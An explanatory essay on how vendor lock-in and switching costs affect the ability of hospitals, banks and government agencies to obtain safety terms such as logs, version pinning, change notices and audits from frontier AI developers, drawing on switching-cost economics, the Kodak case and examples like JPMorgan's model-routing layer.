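# Vendor lock-in, switching costs and buyers' leverage over AI safety

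## What organisations buy from AI developers and what makes them hard to leave

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train these models and sell access to them. Deployers are organisations that use a model in their own work or products. Most deployers never hold a copy of the model. They send requests over the internet to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and they pay for the answers. The supplier can change, restrict or end the service, and the deployer sees little of how it works. So some deployers also want safety terms in the contract, such as records of what the model did, warning before it changes, and evidence that someone tested it for dangerous behaviour. A deployer has leverage if it can obtain a term that the supplier would not have offered unasked.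 Vendor lock-in, in which a customer would like to leave but finds it too expensive, may take that leverage away.

### Following one purchase

A hospital might want a triage assistant, software that reads a patient's description of their symptoms and suggests how urgently they need to be seen. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), written for American healthcare organisations that buy AI from outside, classes AI-driven triage as "high impact", one step below systems whose failure could directly kill someone.

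The hospital will probably buy from a software company, the integrator, rather than build on a frontier model itself. The integrator has designed the screens, connected them to the patient records and written the prompts (the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave). It rents the model, which the developer trained, through a cloud host such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another when its inputs materially enable the other's AI work, so here the developer is upstream and the hospital is at the far downstream end. One firm often fills several roles. Google, for example, trains models and also runs a cloud. The chain can also be shorter. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI released healthcare configurations on 24 November 2026 that pair its models with surrounding software for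 clinical questions, and a large hospital with its own engineers could build on those directly.

The hospital has a contract only with the integrator. The integrator has a contract with the cloud host and, depending on the model, with the developer as well. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of Anthropic's models, and anyone who uses one there accepts Anthropic's commercial terms. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the customer, here the integrator, pays the cloud provider rather than Anthropic, and Anthropic accepts no responsibility for the cloud platform. Anthropic's terms treat the hospital only as one of the "Users" whom the customer serves.

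A hospital that wants something from the developer therefore has to get it through the integrator, using a flow-down clause, which is a duty in the main contract that the contractor must also impose on its own suppliers. But the integrator can pass on only the rights and commitments it has obtained from the developer. Anthropic's standard terms on Amazon's cloud provide the service "as is" and cap most liability at twelve months' fees. Anthropic can change the terms by posting new ones thirty days ahead, and it can suspend a customer it reasonably believes to be breaking its usage rules. The customer must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how it uses the model, but the sections on trust and safety and on warranties give it no matching right to ask how Anthropic tested the model. These are opening terms that both sides can replace by signing an amendment, and a customer's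 leverage would show in the changes it obtains.

Less information reaches those further along the same route. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why the end user may not know about a risk: suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may never have noticed the risk, or it may appear only when several firms' components work together. Developers also often hold the logs and performance data that a hospital would need to explain a failure, as the health lawyer Alaap Shah points out in Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance*. Public sources will not fill the gap. Cen and colleagues built their map from more than 13,000 public documents and warn that it omits private deals.

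### The terms a deployer might ask for

Auditability is the degree to which a buyer or outside examiner can check how a system behaved and how it was built and tested. Most of the terms below serve one half of that definition or the other. (An agent, in the first row, is a model that acts through other software over many steps, for instance by booking an appointment.)

| Safety term | What the hospital could do with it | What it takes from the supplier |
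|---|---|---|
| Logs of inputs, outputs and agent actions | Reconstruct why the assistant sent a patient home | Storage and an export function |
| Fixed model version | Keep the model that its clinicians tested | Running an old model for everyone who still uses it |
| Notice of changes | Retest before a new version reaches patients | A message sent earlier |
| Incident reports | Stop using a function that failed elsewhere | A system for detecting incidents, then a message |
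| Test results | See whether anyone looked for the failures that matter in triage | A safety evaluation of the model |
| Access for outside testers | Have experts check the developer's claims | Opening confidential records and systems |
| Control over safeguards | Decide when the assistant must refuse, hand over to a nurse or stop | A setting, if one exists; otherwise new engineering |

Buyers can draw on published contract terms. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests 30 days' notice of ordinary updates and 72 hours' notice of security patches, a right to delay or reject an update, help with rolling one back, and notice of security incidents within 24 to 48 hours. It also wants the vendor to disclose any third-party models inside the product. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document without official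 standing. Its clauses require the supplier to keep automatic logs for the life of the contract and hand them over at the end, with real-time access as an option. The supplier's technical documents must let the buyer or a third party assess compliance, and staff must be able to halt the system with a stop button or similar.

The integrator may not be able to honour such a clause even if it is in the hospital's contract. The clearest example is a promise to keep a fixed model version. Some model names don't refer to a fixed version. OpenAI regularly changes the model behind "chat-latest", for instance, and recommends other models for products in live use. A fixed version avoids silent changes, but the developer eventually retires it. Kim (2026) observes in *When the Model Retires* that after the shutdown date the customer cannot keep the old model the way it could keep an old piece of software.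 OpenAI emails affected customers when it announces a retirement and promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. The hospital guide asks for twelve to eighteen months. An integrator that builds on Claude, Anthropic's model, can promise a year's notice for its own product, but only by moving the product to another model when Anthropic retires the current one, which is the change the hospital wanted a right to refuse. An integrator can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer.

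The right-hand column of the table mixes two kinds of favour, and buyers' leverage differs between them. A supplier can give one hospital its logs, or email it sooner, at little expense and without owing the same to anyone else. But designing a safety evaluation and running it on the model costs much the same whether one customer reads the results or a thousand do. One hospital's fees will rarely justify starting that work, though a developer that has already done it for its own reasons loses little by sharing the results.

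*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside auditors need access to a developer's model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. It recommends that audits cover the whole company, because a model can do harm inside the developer before any customer uses it. The paper describes four levels of assurance and judges the two most demanding not yet feasible, so buyers cannot yet obtain them. Even with a right to audit, public institutions often lack the expertise to use it, and *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes how technical complexity and restricted access frequently make such rights unusable in practice.

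### Why leaving costs money

A switching cost is the one-time expense or loss a buyer incurs by changing suppliers. Vendor lock-in occurs when those costs keep a buyer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, trace such costs to products that do not work together. Lock-in gives a vendor market power over its existing customers, and vendors compete for that power in advance with introductory offers and price wars. If they are right, a hospital should ask for its safety terms before it signs, while suppliers are still competing for its business.

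Switching suppliers is hard partly because some data and models cannot easily be moved. Patient records and past conversations may sit in the supplier's systems in a format that only its software can read, and a cloud host may charge an egress fee for taking data out. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, an appraisal of AI for fertility clinics, reports that clinics commonly cannot retrieve data once it has entered a company's training pipeline. Fine-tuning, the further training of a model on the customer's own examples, can also tie the customer to the supplier. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the customer provides data and expertise, the developer provides the base model and the computers, and the customer gets back a hosted service. The customer can take its examples to a competitor, but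 not the tuned model.

A newer obstacle to leaving is the state that agents build up as they work, which includes reasoning, summaries of earlier steps and memories of a user. OpenAI returns some of this state to customers in encrypted form, according to *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article from the company Mozilla.ai. Customers can store the encrypted items and send them back to OpenAI, but cannot read them or translate them for another developer's model. Mozilla.ai has a stake in the complaint because it is building its own control layer for managing models. It concedes that a plain-text summary can carry an agent's conclusions over to another model.

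The rest is work that someone has to do again. Engineers must rewrite the connections to the developer's particular interfaces, which *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) lists among the main sources of lock-in in cloud software. They must also adapt the prompts. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) explains that a prompt tuned to one model can make another look worse than it is, so engineers have to do some rewriting before they can even compare two models fairly. Nurses who know when to overrule the old assistant have to learn what mistakes the new one makes.

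The hospital must then repeat its safety validation, because a system that did well in a demonstration may do worse on the hospital's own data and routines. The more thoroughly the hospital tested the first assistant, the more testing it has to repeat for the second, so the customers most likely to want safety terms may also face the highest switching costs.

Contracts can make leaving harder by requiring minimum spending, setting multi-year terms or offering discounts that end when the customer leaves, but Anthropic's standard commercial terms let a customer terminate at any time by giving notice. A customer on those terms who switches to another developer must still redo its prompts, interfaces and tests.

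Switching costs also depend on which supplier the buyer is trying to leave. An integrator may swap one model for another inside the same cloud account, while the hospital cannot easily leave the integrator because its records and habits are built around the integrator's product. Customers also bear some of these costs even if they stay. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* puts the cycle of retirement and migration at roughly twelve months, so a customer that stays with its developer also has to rewrite prompts and repeat tests. Only the extra cost of moving to a different developer ties the customer to its current one.

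### Leaving, complaining and buying together

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers can respond when a firm's quality declines. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and try to get the firm to do better, which he called voice. When customers leave, the firm loses revenue but learns only that something is wrong, whereas complaints can identify the problem. For example, a developer that loses a hospital's account won't learn that the hospital needed logs unless the hospital says so.

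Negotiating a contract is a form of what Hirschman called voice, and it usually works better when the customer can also leave, which he called exit. How hard a hospital can push depends on its outside option, the best alternative it has if the talks fail. But Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. When a public school declines, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, and the school loses the critics who could have told it what to fix. Customers who can't leave may speak up more. So a locked-in hospital has good reason to complain but little leverage. It also has to notice a problem first, and a model can become less safe without any sign in daily use. Logs and test results are worth having partly because the hospital needs them to raise any other complaint.

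Joint buying best suits the expensive terms, since a hundred hospitals together can ask for an evaluation that none could get alone. So far, public buyers have mostly shared paperwork. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* come from a community of public buyers that published its first set in September 2023, and have a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other AI. In Britain, *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* reports a workshop suggestion that the National Health Service's purchasing frameworks should hold each supplier's compliance documents, such as clinical evidence and model cards (short descriptions of a model and its limits). Brundage and colleagues propose that governments make audits of frontier developers part of public procurement. Shared wording saves legal fees and helps suppliers know what to expect,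 but it puts pressure on them only if buyers also refuse to sign without it. When hospitals negotiate separately, a supplier can strike out a model clause as easily as one a hospital wrote itself.

People disagree about how much these levers are worth when there are few developers and switching between them is costly. Some argue that lock-in removes the leverage, because a supplier that knows its customer cannot leave has little reason to make concessions. Others reply that developers still compete hard for business, that many customers can switch or use several suppliers at once, and that a government or a very large company can demand terms that then spread to everyone else. A third position is that buyer pressure is no substitute for safety law, whether or not lock-in weakens it, because buyers bargain for what they themselves need, and the worst harms from a frontier model may fall on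 people who never bought anything.

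## The argument that lock-in leaves buyers unable to demand safety terms

The argument that lock-in removes buyers' leverage is based on incentives, so people can accept it without believing that AI developers are careless or greedy. Economists worked it out for prices in the 1980s, and most of it also applies to safety terms, with some important exceptions.

### Low prices first, worse terms later

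*Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) showed that when customers face switching costs, suppliers may compete hard for them early on and later charge what a cartel would, without any agreement to do so.

Farrell and Klemperer give the simplest version in their survey. Two identical suppliers compete for one buyer over two periods, and neither can commit in the first period to a price for the second. Providing the service costs c per period, and changing supplier costs the buyer s. In the second period the rival cannot profitably charge less than c, and the buyer would also have to pay s to move, so the incumbent can charge just under c + s. Both suppliers anticipate this profit, so they compete for the buyer by cutting the first-period price to c − s. If the service costs $4m per period and moving costs $3m, the buyer pays $1m and then $7m.

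The total is $8m, the same as the buyer would have paid without switching costs, so in this version lock-in does the buyer no harm over the whole relationship. It does harm the buyer under more realistic assumptions. For instance, suppliers may spend their expected profits on marketing instead of discounts, or avoid very low opening prices because these attract customers who will never buy again. Farrell and Klemperer think that, on balance, switching costs raise prices and profits.

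They also point out that suppliers can exploit locked-in customers through low quality as easily as through high prices. A supplier that could raise its price by $3m could instead keep the price the same and let its testing, support and warnings worsen until the buyer is $3m worse off.

Oliver Williamson, whom Farrell and Klemperer quote, called the change at signing the "fundamental transformation". Several suppliers compete for the contract, but afterwards the winner has an advantage over the others because it controls assets specific to the relationship. This makes hold-up possible, in which one party uses the other's sunk investment to extract better terms than it could have got at the start. Hold-up depends on the contract leaving some future prices or qualities unsettled, and real contracts leave many unsettled. A hospital's contract might require incident reports for a triage assistant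 that only answers questions, but not cover the agent that the integrator adds two years later. By then the hospital has fitted its records and its nurses' habits to the product, and it has to ask for reports on the agent's mistakes from a supplier that would be expensive to replace.

### When a threat to leave is credible

How high do switching costs have to be before a buyer's threat loses its force? Suppose a rival developer offers a safety term that the buyer's present supplier, the incumbent, refuses. The term is worth a per year to the buyer. In every other respect the incumbent is better or cheaper, by v per year. The contract has T years left, the buyer is free to end it early, and moving costs s once. Ignoring interest, the buyer gains T × (a − v) − s by moving. Its threat to leave is therefore credible only if

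a > v + s/T.

Suppose an incumbent vendor has an advantage of $0.2m a year, three years remain, and moving costs $3m. A safety term must then be worth more than $1.2m a year to justify switching, so a buyer who values it at $0.5m a year can't credibly threaten to leave. If moving costs only $0.6m, the threshold falls to $0.4m a year and the same term makes the threat credible.

The threshold also changes over time, so the same hospital can be locked in at one point and free to leave months later. With one year left instead of three, a moving cost of $0.6m gives a threshold of $0.8m, and the hospital is stuck again until the next renewal. A model's retirement makes leaving easier. If moving to a rival would cost $3m but moving to the incumbent's replacement model would cost $2.4m, only the $0.6m difference counts against leaving.

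If no rival offers the term, then a is zero and the buyer stays even when moving costs nothing. So when nobody in a market obtains deep audits, the reason may be that customers are locked in or that no developer sells such audits. Lower switching costs would help only in the first case.

A supplier weighs the cost of a safety term against the margin it would lose if buyers left. Suppose the term is a new safety evaluation that costs $10m to build, and each buyer brings in $3m of margin over its contract. Building the evaluation to keep one buyer would leave the supplier $7m worse off, while building it to keep four would leave it $2m better off. Only buyers who would otherwise leave count, so a hundred locked-in hospitals that all want the evaluation add nothing to the margin at risk.

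Even those four have leverage only if they would accept nothing cheaper than the evaluation, perhaps because their insurers insist on it. A buyer with the lower moving cost gains $0.3m over three years by leaving. A discount of slightly more than $0.1m a year would keep it, and the supplier would much rather give the discount than build the evaluation. So a credible threat to leave gets the buyer a concession, but that concession may well be a discount rather than the evaluation.

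A good reply to this argument is that a locked-in buyer can offer to pay for safety terms. If providing logs costs the supplier $0.1m a year and the logs are worth $0.5m to the hospital, both gain from a sale at any price in between. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs and Non-Linear Pricing* (Gabrielsen and Vagstad, 2002), which responds to Klemperer, reaches a related result. When suppliers can charge a fixed fee as well as a price per unit, they set the socially optimal unit prices, and switching costs affect only how suppliers and customers divide the gains. By the same reasoning, a locked-in hospital would still get its logs but would pay too much for them.

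This reply seems right for cheap terms that a supplier can sell to one customer at a time. It works less well for an evaluation that benefits everyone who uses the model, since each hospital would rather another paid for it. It also works badly when the supplier expects the results to be embarrassing, because no hospital's fee is likely to make up for the embarrassment.

### Whose wishes set the quality

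In a 1975 article, Michael Spence analysed a monopolist that chooses both the price and the quality of its product. The monopolist wants to know how much more it could charge for a better product, which depends on the marginal customer, the one who is only just willing to buy. Customers who would have bought anyway may value the improvement far more, but the price does not reflect how much more.

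In an invented example, a developer has twenty customers, charges them all the same price and wants to keep them all. Fifteen are locked in and would each value an evaluation that costs $10m to build at $1.5m over three years. The other five could easily leave and would each value it at only $0.3m. The evaluation is worth $24m to the customers in total. But the developer can raise its price by only $0.3m over the three years before the five start to leave. That would bring in $6m, which is less than the evaluation costs, so the developer doesn't build it.

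The developer could also supply more safety than the average customer wants, if the five mobile customers were banks with strict regulators and cared more about safety than the other fifteen. Spence's argument therefore shows that suppliers with market power respond to the customers they might lose, who by definition don't include tied customers. It doesn't show that these suppliers always skimp on quality. Spence was writing about a monopoly, whereas several developers sell frontier models. The argument carries over to the extent that each developer has something like a monopoly over the customers who have already built on its model.

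A supplier can partly escape the problem by selling several versions of its product. Sellers routinely do this, as when a technology company offers basic and premium editions of the same software (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026). A developer could put longer log storage and earlier notice of changes in a premium edition, and hospitals that want those terms would buy it. But if both editions run on the same model, the developer cannot vary the model's safety between them.

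### Why safety may fare worse than price

Customers notice a price rise when the bill arrives, but they may not notice a decline in safety in daily use. A supplier that wants to make more money from a locked-in customer therefore has a reason to cut safety work rather than raise prices.

Farrell and Klemperer warn that when future quality is hard to write into a contract, agreeing on future prices does not easily remove the inefficiency of lock-in. If the contract stops a supplier from charging more, its main way to profit from the customer's dependence is to cut costs on whatever the contract leaves out.

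Poor visibility also weakens the threat to leave, because the buyer cannot be sure that the rival's safety term is any good. The buyer with the low moving cost had a threshold of $0.4m a year. If it thinks there is an even chance that the rival's promised incident reports will be useless, a term worth $0.5m counts for only $0.25m, which is below its threshold, so it stays. With good evidence about the reports, it might have left. Test results and outside audits therefore also help buyers compare suppliers, and the developers that would compare badly have the most reason to withhold them.

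Other risks appear after the contract is signed. A buyer can estimate next year's usage and negotiate a price for it, but it cannot easily negotiate a test for a dangerous behaviour that nobody has yet seen in a model. It could ask for a general right to demand new tests, but the supplier could not estimate the cost and would either refuse or charge heavily. Williamson's account of incomplete contracts applies most strongly here, because much of what matters for safety is settled after the buyer has become dependent.

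### Bargaining before the buyer is tied

The main objection is that a sensible buyer will settle its safety terms before it signs. In the two-period model, competition protects even a short-sighted buyer, because suppliers give up their expected later profits by offering better terms at the start.

But suppliers bid away those later profits in money. The buyer in that economic model gets a $3m discount to make up for bad terms later, which is fair compensation for a high price but much less so for an AI model that nobody tested properly. A supplier competing for a short-sighted buyer will offer whatever the buyer notices. Klemperer's *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (1987) found that far-sighted customers, who expect the most successful supplier to charge more later, respond less to initial price cuts, which softens the early competition that was supposed to protect them.

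The US Supreme Court considered a version of the objection in *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services* (1992). Kodak sold photocopiers and microfilm equipment in competition with other manufacturers. In the early 1980s, independent firms began to repair Kodak machines for much less than Kodak charged. In 1985 and 1986, Kodak restricted parts sales to owners who used its repair service or did their own repairs, and eighteen of the independent firms sued. Kodak argued that competition for new machines protected existing owners, because people would buy from other manufacturers if Kodak exploited its customers over repairs.

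The Court refused, by six votes to three, to accept this as a general rule. A buyer comparing machines by lifetime cost would have to predict breakdowns, repair prices and the cost of lost time, and some of that information does not exist on the day of purchase. Many buyers don't try. The Court noted that state and local governments often had one department buy the equipment and another pay for repairs, and that federal purchasing rules also made it hard to consider the whole cost. Kodak's repair prices had risen, but nobody had shown that its equipment sales fell. Patterson, in *Product Definition, Product Information, and Market Power*, takes the decision to mean that a supplier can have market power simply because buyers are uncertain about a product's cost and quality. If that can happen with photocopiers, it should happen more easily with frontier models, whose failures are harder to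 predict.

The decision supports this argument less than it may seem to. The Court held only that the repair firms could take their case to trial, and said that Kodak's arguments might prove correct. Gleklen (2012), in *The ISO Litigation Legacy of Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services*, reports that defendants won almost all the similar cases that followed, because judges usually required proof that the supplier had changed its policy after customers were locked in. Honeywell won because it had consistently restricted its components. Domino's won against its franchisees because they could assess its rules on supplies before they signed. Gleklen represented Xerox in one of these cases and so is not neutral, but the pattern across several appeals courts is clear.

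Those judges were deciding whether a supplier had broken competition law, not whether customers got a good deal, but their distinction is still useful here. A hospital that signs up knowing that Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice before it retires a model has had its chance to object or go elsewhere. It has had no such chance with a new kind of failure that first appears in year two. The objection is therefore a good answer to complaints about published terms, but a poor one to complaints about risks that nobody could have named when the contract was signed.

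### The near-free offers to US agencies

American federal agencies recently had an unusually good opportunity to bargain. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise to any participating agency for $1 for a year (GSA, 2025). A GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the earlier price was $191 per user, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. In September xAI offered its Grok models for $0.42 per organisation, which GSA (2025) called the lowest price so far. Google charged $0.47 per agency.

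These are introductory offers of the kind Farrell and Klemperer describe, with prices about as low as they can go. Their survey notes that if the later profits are large enough, a supplier would have to charge less than nothing to pass them all on to the buyer. A supplier that still wants to improve its bid has to add something other than a discount, and it could add safety terms. Besides access, GSA's announcement lists training and a user community for federal employees, which are useful but also teach staff to work with one company's product. The announcement doesn't mention audit rights or test results, though a press release leaves out most of what is in a contract.

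Government agencies have become attached to a supplier before. In a study of federal mainframe computer purchases in the 1970s, cited by Farrell and Klemperer, Greenstein found that agencies tended to buy again from the company they already used, even after accounting for other reasons why the two might suit each other.

Pricing after the initial AI offers expired only partly fits the theory. From October 2026, OpenAI replaced its flat $1 price with usage-based charges, discounted by 50% for 27 months, according to GSA. Anthropic replaced its near-free offer with a 40% discount the same month, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Google may have kept its price a little longer. Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, reported another extension of its deal in November.

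Prices rose, as the two-period model predicts, but half the normal price is hardly exploitative. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires a minimum purchase, so an agency can send its work to a competitor at any time. GSA describes the first deals as a way for agencies to try the technology before committing to it, and the later terms are consistent with that. Strong lock-in would have given the suppliers less reason to keep discounting, although one year may be too short for an agency to have built much around a single product. The offers better support the first half of the theory, in which suppliers compete fiercely for new customers, mainly on price.

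### Terms that new customers win for everyone

Locked-in customers may also benefit from the demands of customers who are still choosing a developer. A developer usually publishes one set of standard terms and runs the same model for thousands of companies. If it agrees to give six months' notice before retiring a model because new customers won't sign without it, existing customers get the same notice.

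Farrell and Klemperer analyse the equivalent case for prices, where a supplier must charge old and new customers the same price and so compromises between exploiting the old ones and attracting new ones. In a model by Beggs and Klemperer that they describe, the price is lower when the market grows faster, because new customers matter more. The market for frontier models is growing very fast, so this protection for existing customers may be at its strongest now, and it should weaken as growth slows. Even with a single price, Farrell and Klemperer expect switching costs to raise prices on the whole, because a supplier with many tied customers has more to lose by cutting its price to attract new ones, and its rivals know this.

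Kodak made the same argument in court, saying that large, well-informed buyers would hold down the price of the whole package for everyone else. The Court doubted this for two reasons. If well-informed buyers are few, a supplier may find it more profitable to lose them and keep overcharging the rest. And if the supplier can offer them a separate deal, their bargaining doesn't help anyone else. AI developers can offer separate deals too. A large bank, for example, can negotiate a private amendment that leaves the published standard terms unchanged.

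A vendor can limit an audit right or a promise of early warning to one customer's contract, but a repair to the model itself reaches everyone who uses that version, including customers who didn't ask for it. The lock-in argument may therefore be too pessimistic about some of the most expensive safety work, provided that enough new customers want it and can tell whether they are getting it.

### When the supplier competes with its customers

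Some developers, unlike the suppliers discussed so far, have a reason to want their customers to do badly, because they sell finished products as well as models. An integrator that builds a triage assistant on an OpenAI model, for example, now has to compete with OpenAI's own healthcare configurations. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) formally models this situation as vertical foreclosure, in which a company that controls an input uses that control to weaken its competitors further down the supply chain. The input here is inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests.

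In Besanson's model one developer sells access to many integrators and also runs its own application. It chooses how good a service to give itself and how good a service to give them, where service means speed, capacity, the amount of text the model can take in, and access to features. The developer serves itself better than the integrators if

α · m · u · [(1 − u) + r] > p · ρ · η / q.

The left side is what the developer's own application gains from the difference in quality. It depends on how much of an application's quality comes from inference (α), the profit margin (m) and market share (u) of the developer's application, and the share of each competing integrator (r). The right side is the income from access fees that the developer would put at risk. It depends on the fee (p), the chance that an integrator takes part (ρ), how sharply that chance responds to quality (η) and the quality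 the integrators receive (q). So the gap in service is larger when the developer's own product is very profitable, and smaller when access fees are high or integrators are quick to leave.

Besanson then adds switching costs over two periods and gets a pattern called "open early, closed late". The developer treats integrators as well as it treats itself while they are deciding what to build on. Once they have built on its model, it lowers the quality they get until they are only just willing to stay. This is Farrell and Klemperer's result with quality in place of price. The developer also has a second motive, because any customer the integrator loses may come to the developer. Besanson doesn't model safety terms, but the same motive could apply to them, because an integrator that cannot give a hospital proper logs or warning of changes has a weaker product to sell.

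The paper also estimates the gap for particular companies, but those figures deserve little weight. Besanson calls them illustrative and says they are not measurements. They also don't seem to follow from the formula. With the paper's values for Google, the gap cannot exceed 0.08 whatever the market shares, yet the paper reports 0.27.

Real cases are hard to judge. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson treats the episode as a hypothesis to test, because ordinary capacity shortages or changes in what people used the model for could have produced the same complaints. If software developers could not settle whether their supplier's service had declined, a hospital is unlikely to be able to.

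The model's biggest limitation is that it contains only one supplier, while Besanson counts three major ones selling to businesses in April 2026. Besanson argues that a company can still depend on one developer once its data, tools and software design all assume that developer's model. This is true of some integrators, but the model assumes the dependence that the lock-in argument needs to establish. It can therefore show what a developer might do to dependent customers, but not how many customers are dependent. Besanson accepts that software that routes requests between different developers' models weakens the incentive to degrade service. Microsoft, which had long relied on OpenAI's models for its Copilot assistant, added Anthropic's Claude as an alternative in 2025 and 2026, and Besanson attributes the change partly to competition.

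## The argument that competition and large buyers keep developers responsive

People who think buyers still have leverage point to Microsoft and other large customers that have added a second developer. They argue that buyers can have leverage despite switching costs, as long as the developer believes an important customer could move enough work to a competitor to hurt its business. If what that customer negotiates then becomes part of the standard product, smaller customers benefit without having to bargain.

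### Competing for the same accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on selling to banks, hospitals, law firms and government agencies, which Fortune (2026) calls the "load-bearing pillar" of their business model. A bank that invites both to bid can ask each for one price with incident reports and another without. If even one developer agrees, the bank has a rival offer to show the others. A developer that trails on capability may find it cheaper to promise six months' notice of changes than to train a better model.

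The same competition can leave buyers more dependent later. According to Fortune, Anthropic is giving the largest financial institutions tools to configure and run their own agents, and is using a joint venture backed by private equity to build Claude into the operations of mid-sized companies. A bank running hundreds of agents with those tools would find it much harder to leave Anthropic. Large buyers therefore have reason to press for safety terms now, while developers are still competing to embed their products.

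### Designing systems so that models can be replaced

Some large buyers have tried to avoid that dependence by building a routing layer, which is software that sits between their applications and the developers' models. When an employee makes a request, the layer checks what the employee may see, adds any relevant documents, chooses a model and translates the request into the format the model's developer expects. It then translates the answer back and can keep a copy of the exchange. To replace a model, engineers write one new translation and change a setting instead of altering every application.

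JPMorgan has a generative AI portal called LLM Suite, which 200,000 employees were using by mid-May 2025. In American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI*, Derek Waldron, the bank's chief analytics officer, explains that his team expected different models to be good at different things and did not want to build around any one of them. Teresa Heitsenrether, who runs data and analytics at the bank, gave the commercial motive in InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan is joining Wall Street's AI productivity war*, saying the plan was "not to be beholden to any one model provider".

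Goldman Sachs built something similar. When it opened its assistant to the whole firm in June 2025, employees could choose among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as open-weight ones, according to Fox Business' *Goldman Sachs announces firmwide launch of AI assistant*. Earlier, the assistant had mostly used models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and NBC Connecticut reported that the bank was still considering Anthropic's. So Goldman added a major supplier without replacing the assistant.

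A routing layer makes some of what a buyer has built portable, but by no means all of it.

| What the buyer has built up | What happens when it changes model |
|---|---|
| Screens and log-ins that staff use | They stay the same |
| Connections to the buyer's own data | They stay the same |
| Record of requests and answers | The buyer keeps it, if the layer stored it |
| Prompts | They carry over as text but may need rewriting |
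| Safety tests | The test cases carry over, but staff must run them again and judge the results |
| A model fine-tuned on the developer's computers | It stays with the old developer |
| Encrypted agent state | The new model cannot read it |
| Security review and data agreement | The buyer needs new ones for each developer |

The last row comes from Costa's *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), which adds that each developer reports usage and spending through its own tools, with its own definitions. A company that buys from three developers has to reconcile three sets of security documents and three data agreements.

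Even so, the layer lets its owner apply some safety controls without negotiating for them. It can log every model's inputs and outputs and block a request or an answer. JPMorgan also tests new models for safety and security before admitting them to LLM Suite, so a developer whose model fails loses access to a very large group of users. But a buyer still depends on the developer for information about training and about incidents at other companies, which the layer can't record.

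A buyer with a routing layer can also threaten to move part of its business, which is more believable than a threat to move everything at once. Suppose a bank spends $40m a year on one developer's models and has already tested a competitor's model on summarising documents. It could send a quarter of its requests to the competitor next week and bring them back if the results disappoint. The first developer would lose $10m a year without the bank ending any contract.

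Keeping the second model ready costs money, because the bank has to test each new version of both. JPMorgan can spread that expense over 200,000 users, but a hospital with one triage assistant cannot. Dividing the spending also makes the buyer a smaller customer of each developer. A bank that pays four developers $10m each may be less likely to get an expensive evaluation from any of them than a bank that pays one developer $40m and could credibly threaten to leave. According to Costa, Morgan Stanley chose a deep partnership with OpenAI alone.

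Several licences may also not give a company several outside options, because it may use each model for a different job. Surveys suggest that most large companies now use more than one developer's models, and Costa, who works in IT services, thinks they do so because the models have become good at different jobs. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, originally built its product on OpenAI's models alone. In 2025 it found that seven models, three of them from developers other than OpenAI, beat its original system on its own legal benchmark. Google's Gemini was best at drafting and OpenAI's o3 was best at pre-trial analysis. Harvey now divides its work among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

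Harvey's experience is good evidence that a company built around one developer can add others, but weaker evidence that this gives it leverage. The condition for a credible threat to leave is a > v + s/T. A routing layer reduces s, the cost of moving, but doesn't change v, the value of whatever the present supplier does better. If Claude is by far the best model for writing a bank's software, the bank can't credibly threaten to stop using it for that work just because it also has licences for Gemini and GPT. The threat is credible for routine tasks, where several models are good enough.

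### When one large order changes the product for everyone

Sometimes a supplier changes its product to win one important customer and then sells the changed product to everybody. That customer acts as a de facto regulator, setting a standard for people who had no part in the deal. This only happens if the customer's business is worth more than the change costs. A $10m evaluation is not worth building for a single buyer that brings in $3m of margin, but it is for a bank that brings in $12m and would not buy without it. The customer also has to specify what it wants clearly enough for the supplier to build it and for someone to check the result.

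Whether others get the feature depends on what it costs to extend. Say that providing it to one more customer costs k, that each other customer would pay w extra for it, and that keeping a separate version without it costs m in total. With n other customers, the supplier does better to give the feature to all of them if

k < w + m/n.

A repair to a model's behaviour passes this test easily, because extending it to other customers costs almost nothing, while running an unrepaired copy for them would be expensive. Extending a right to send inspectors to the developer's offices costs more, because each visit takes up staff time. The developer saves money by refusing visits to other customers, so it will offer visits only to those who pay enough.

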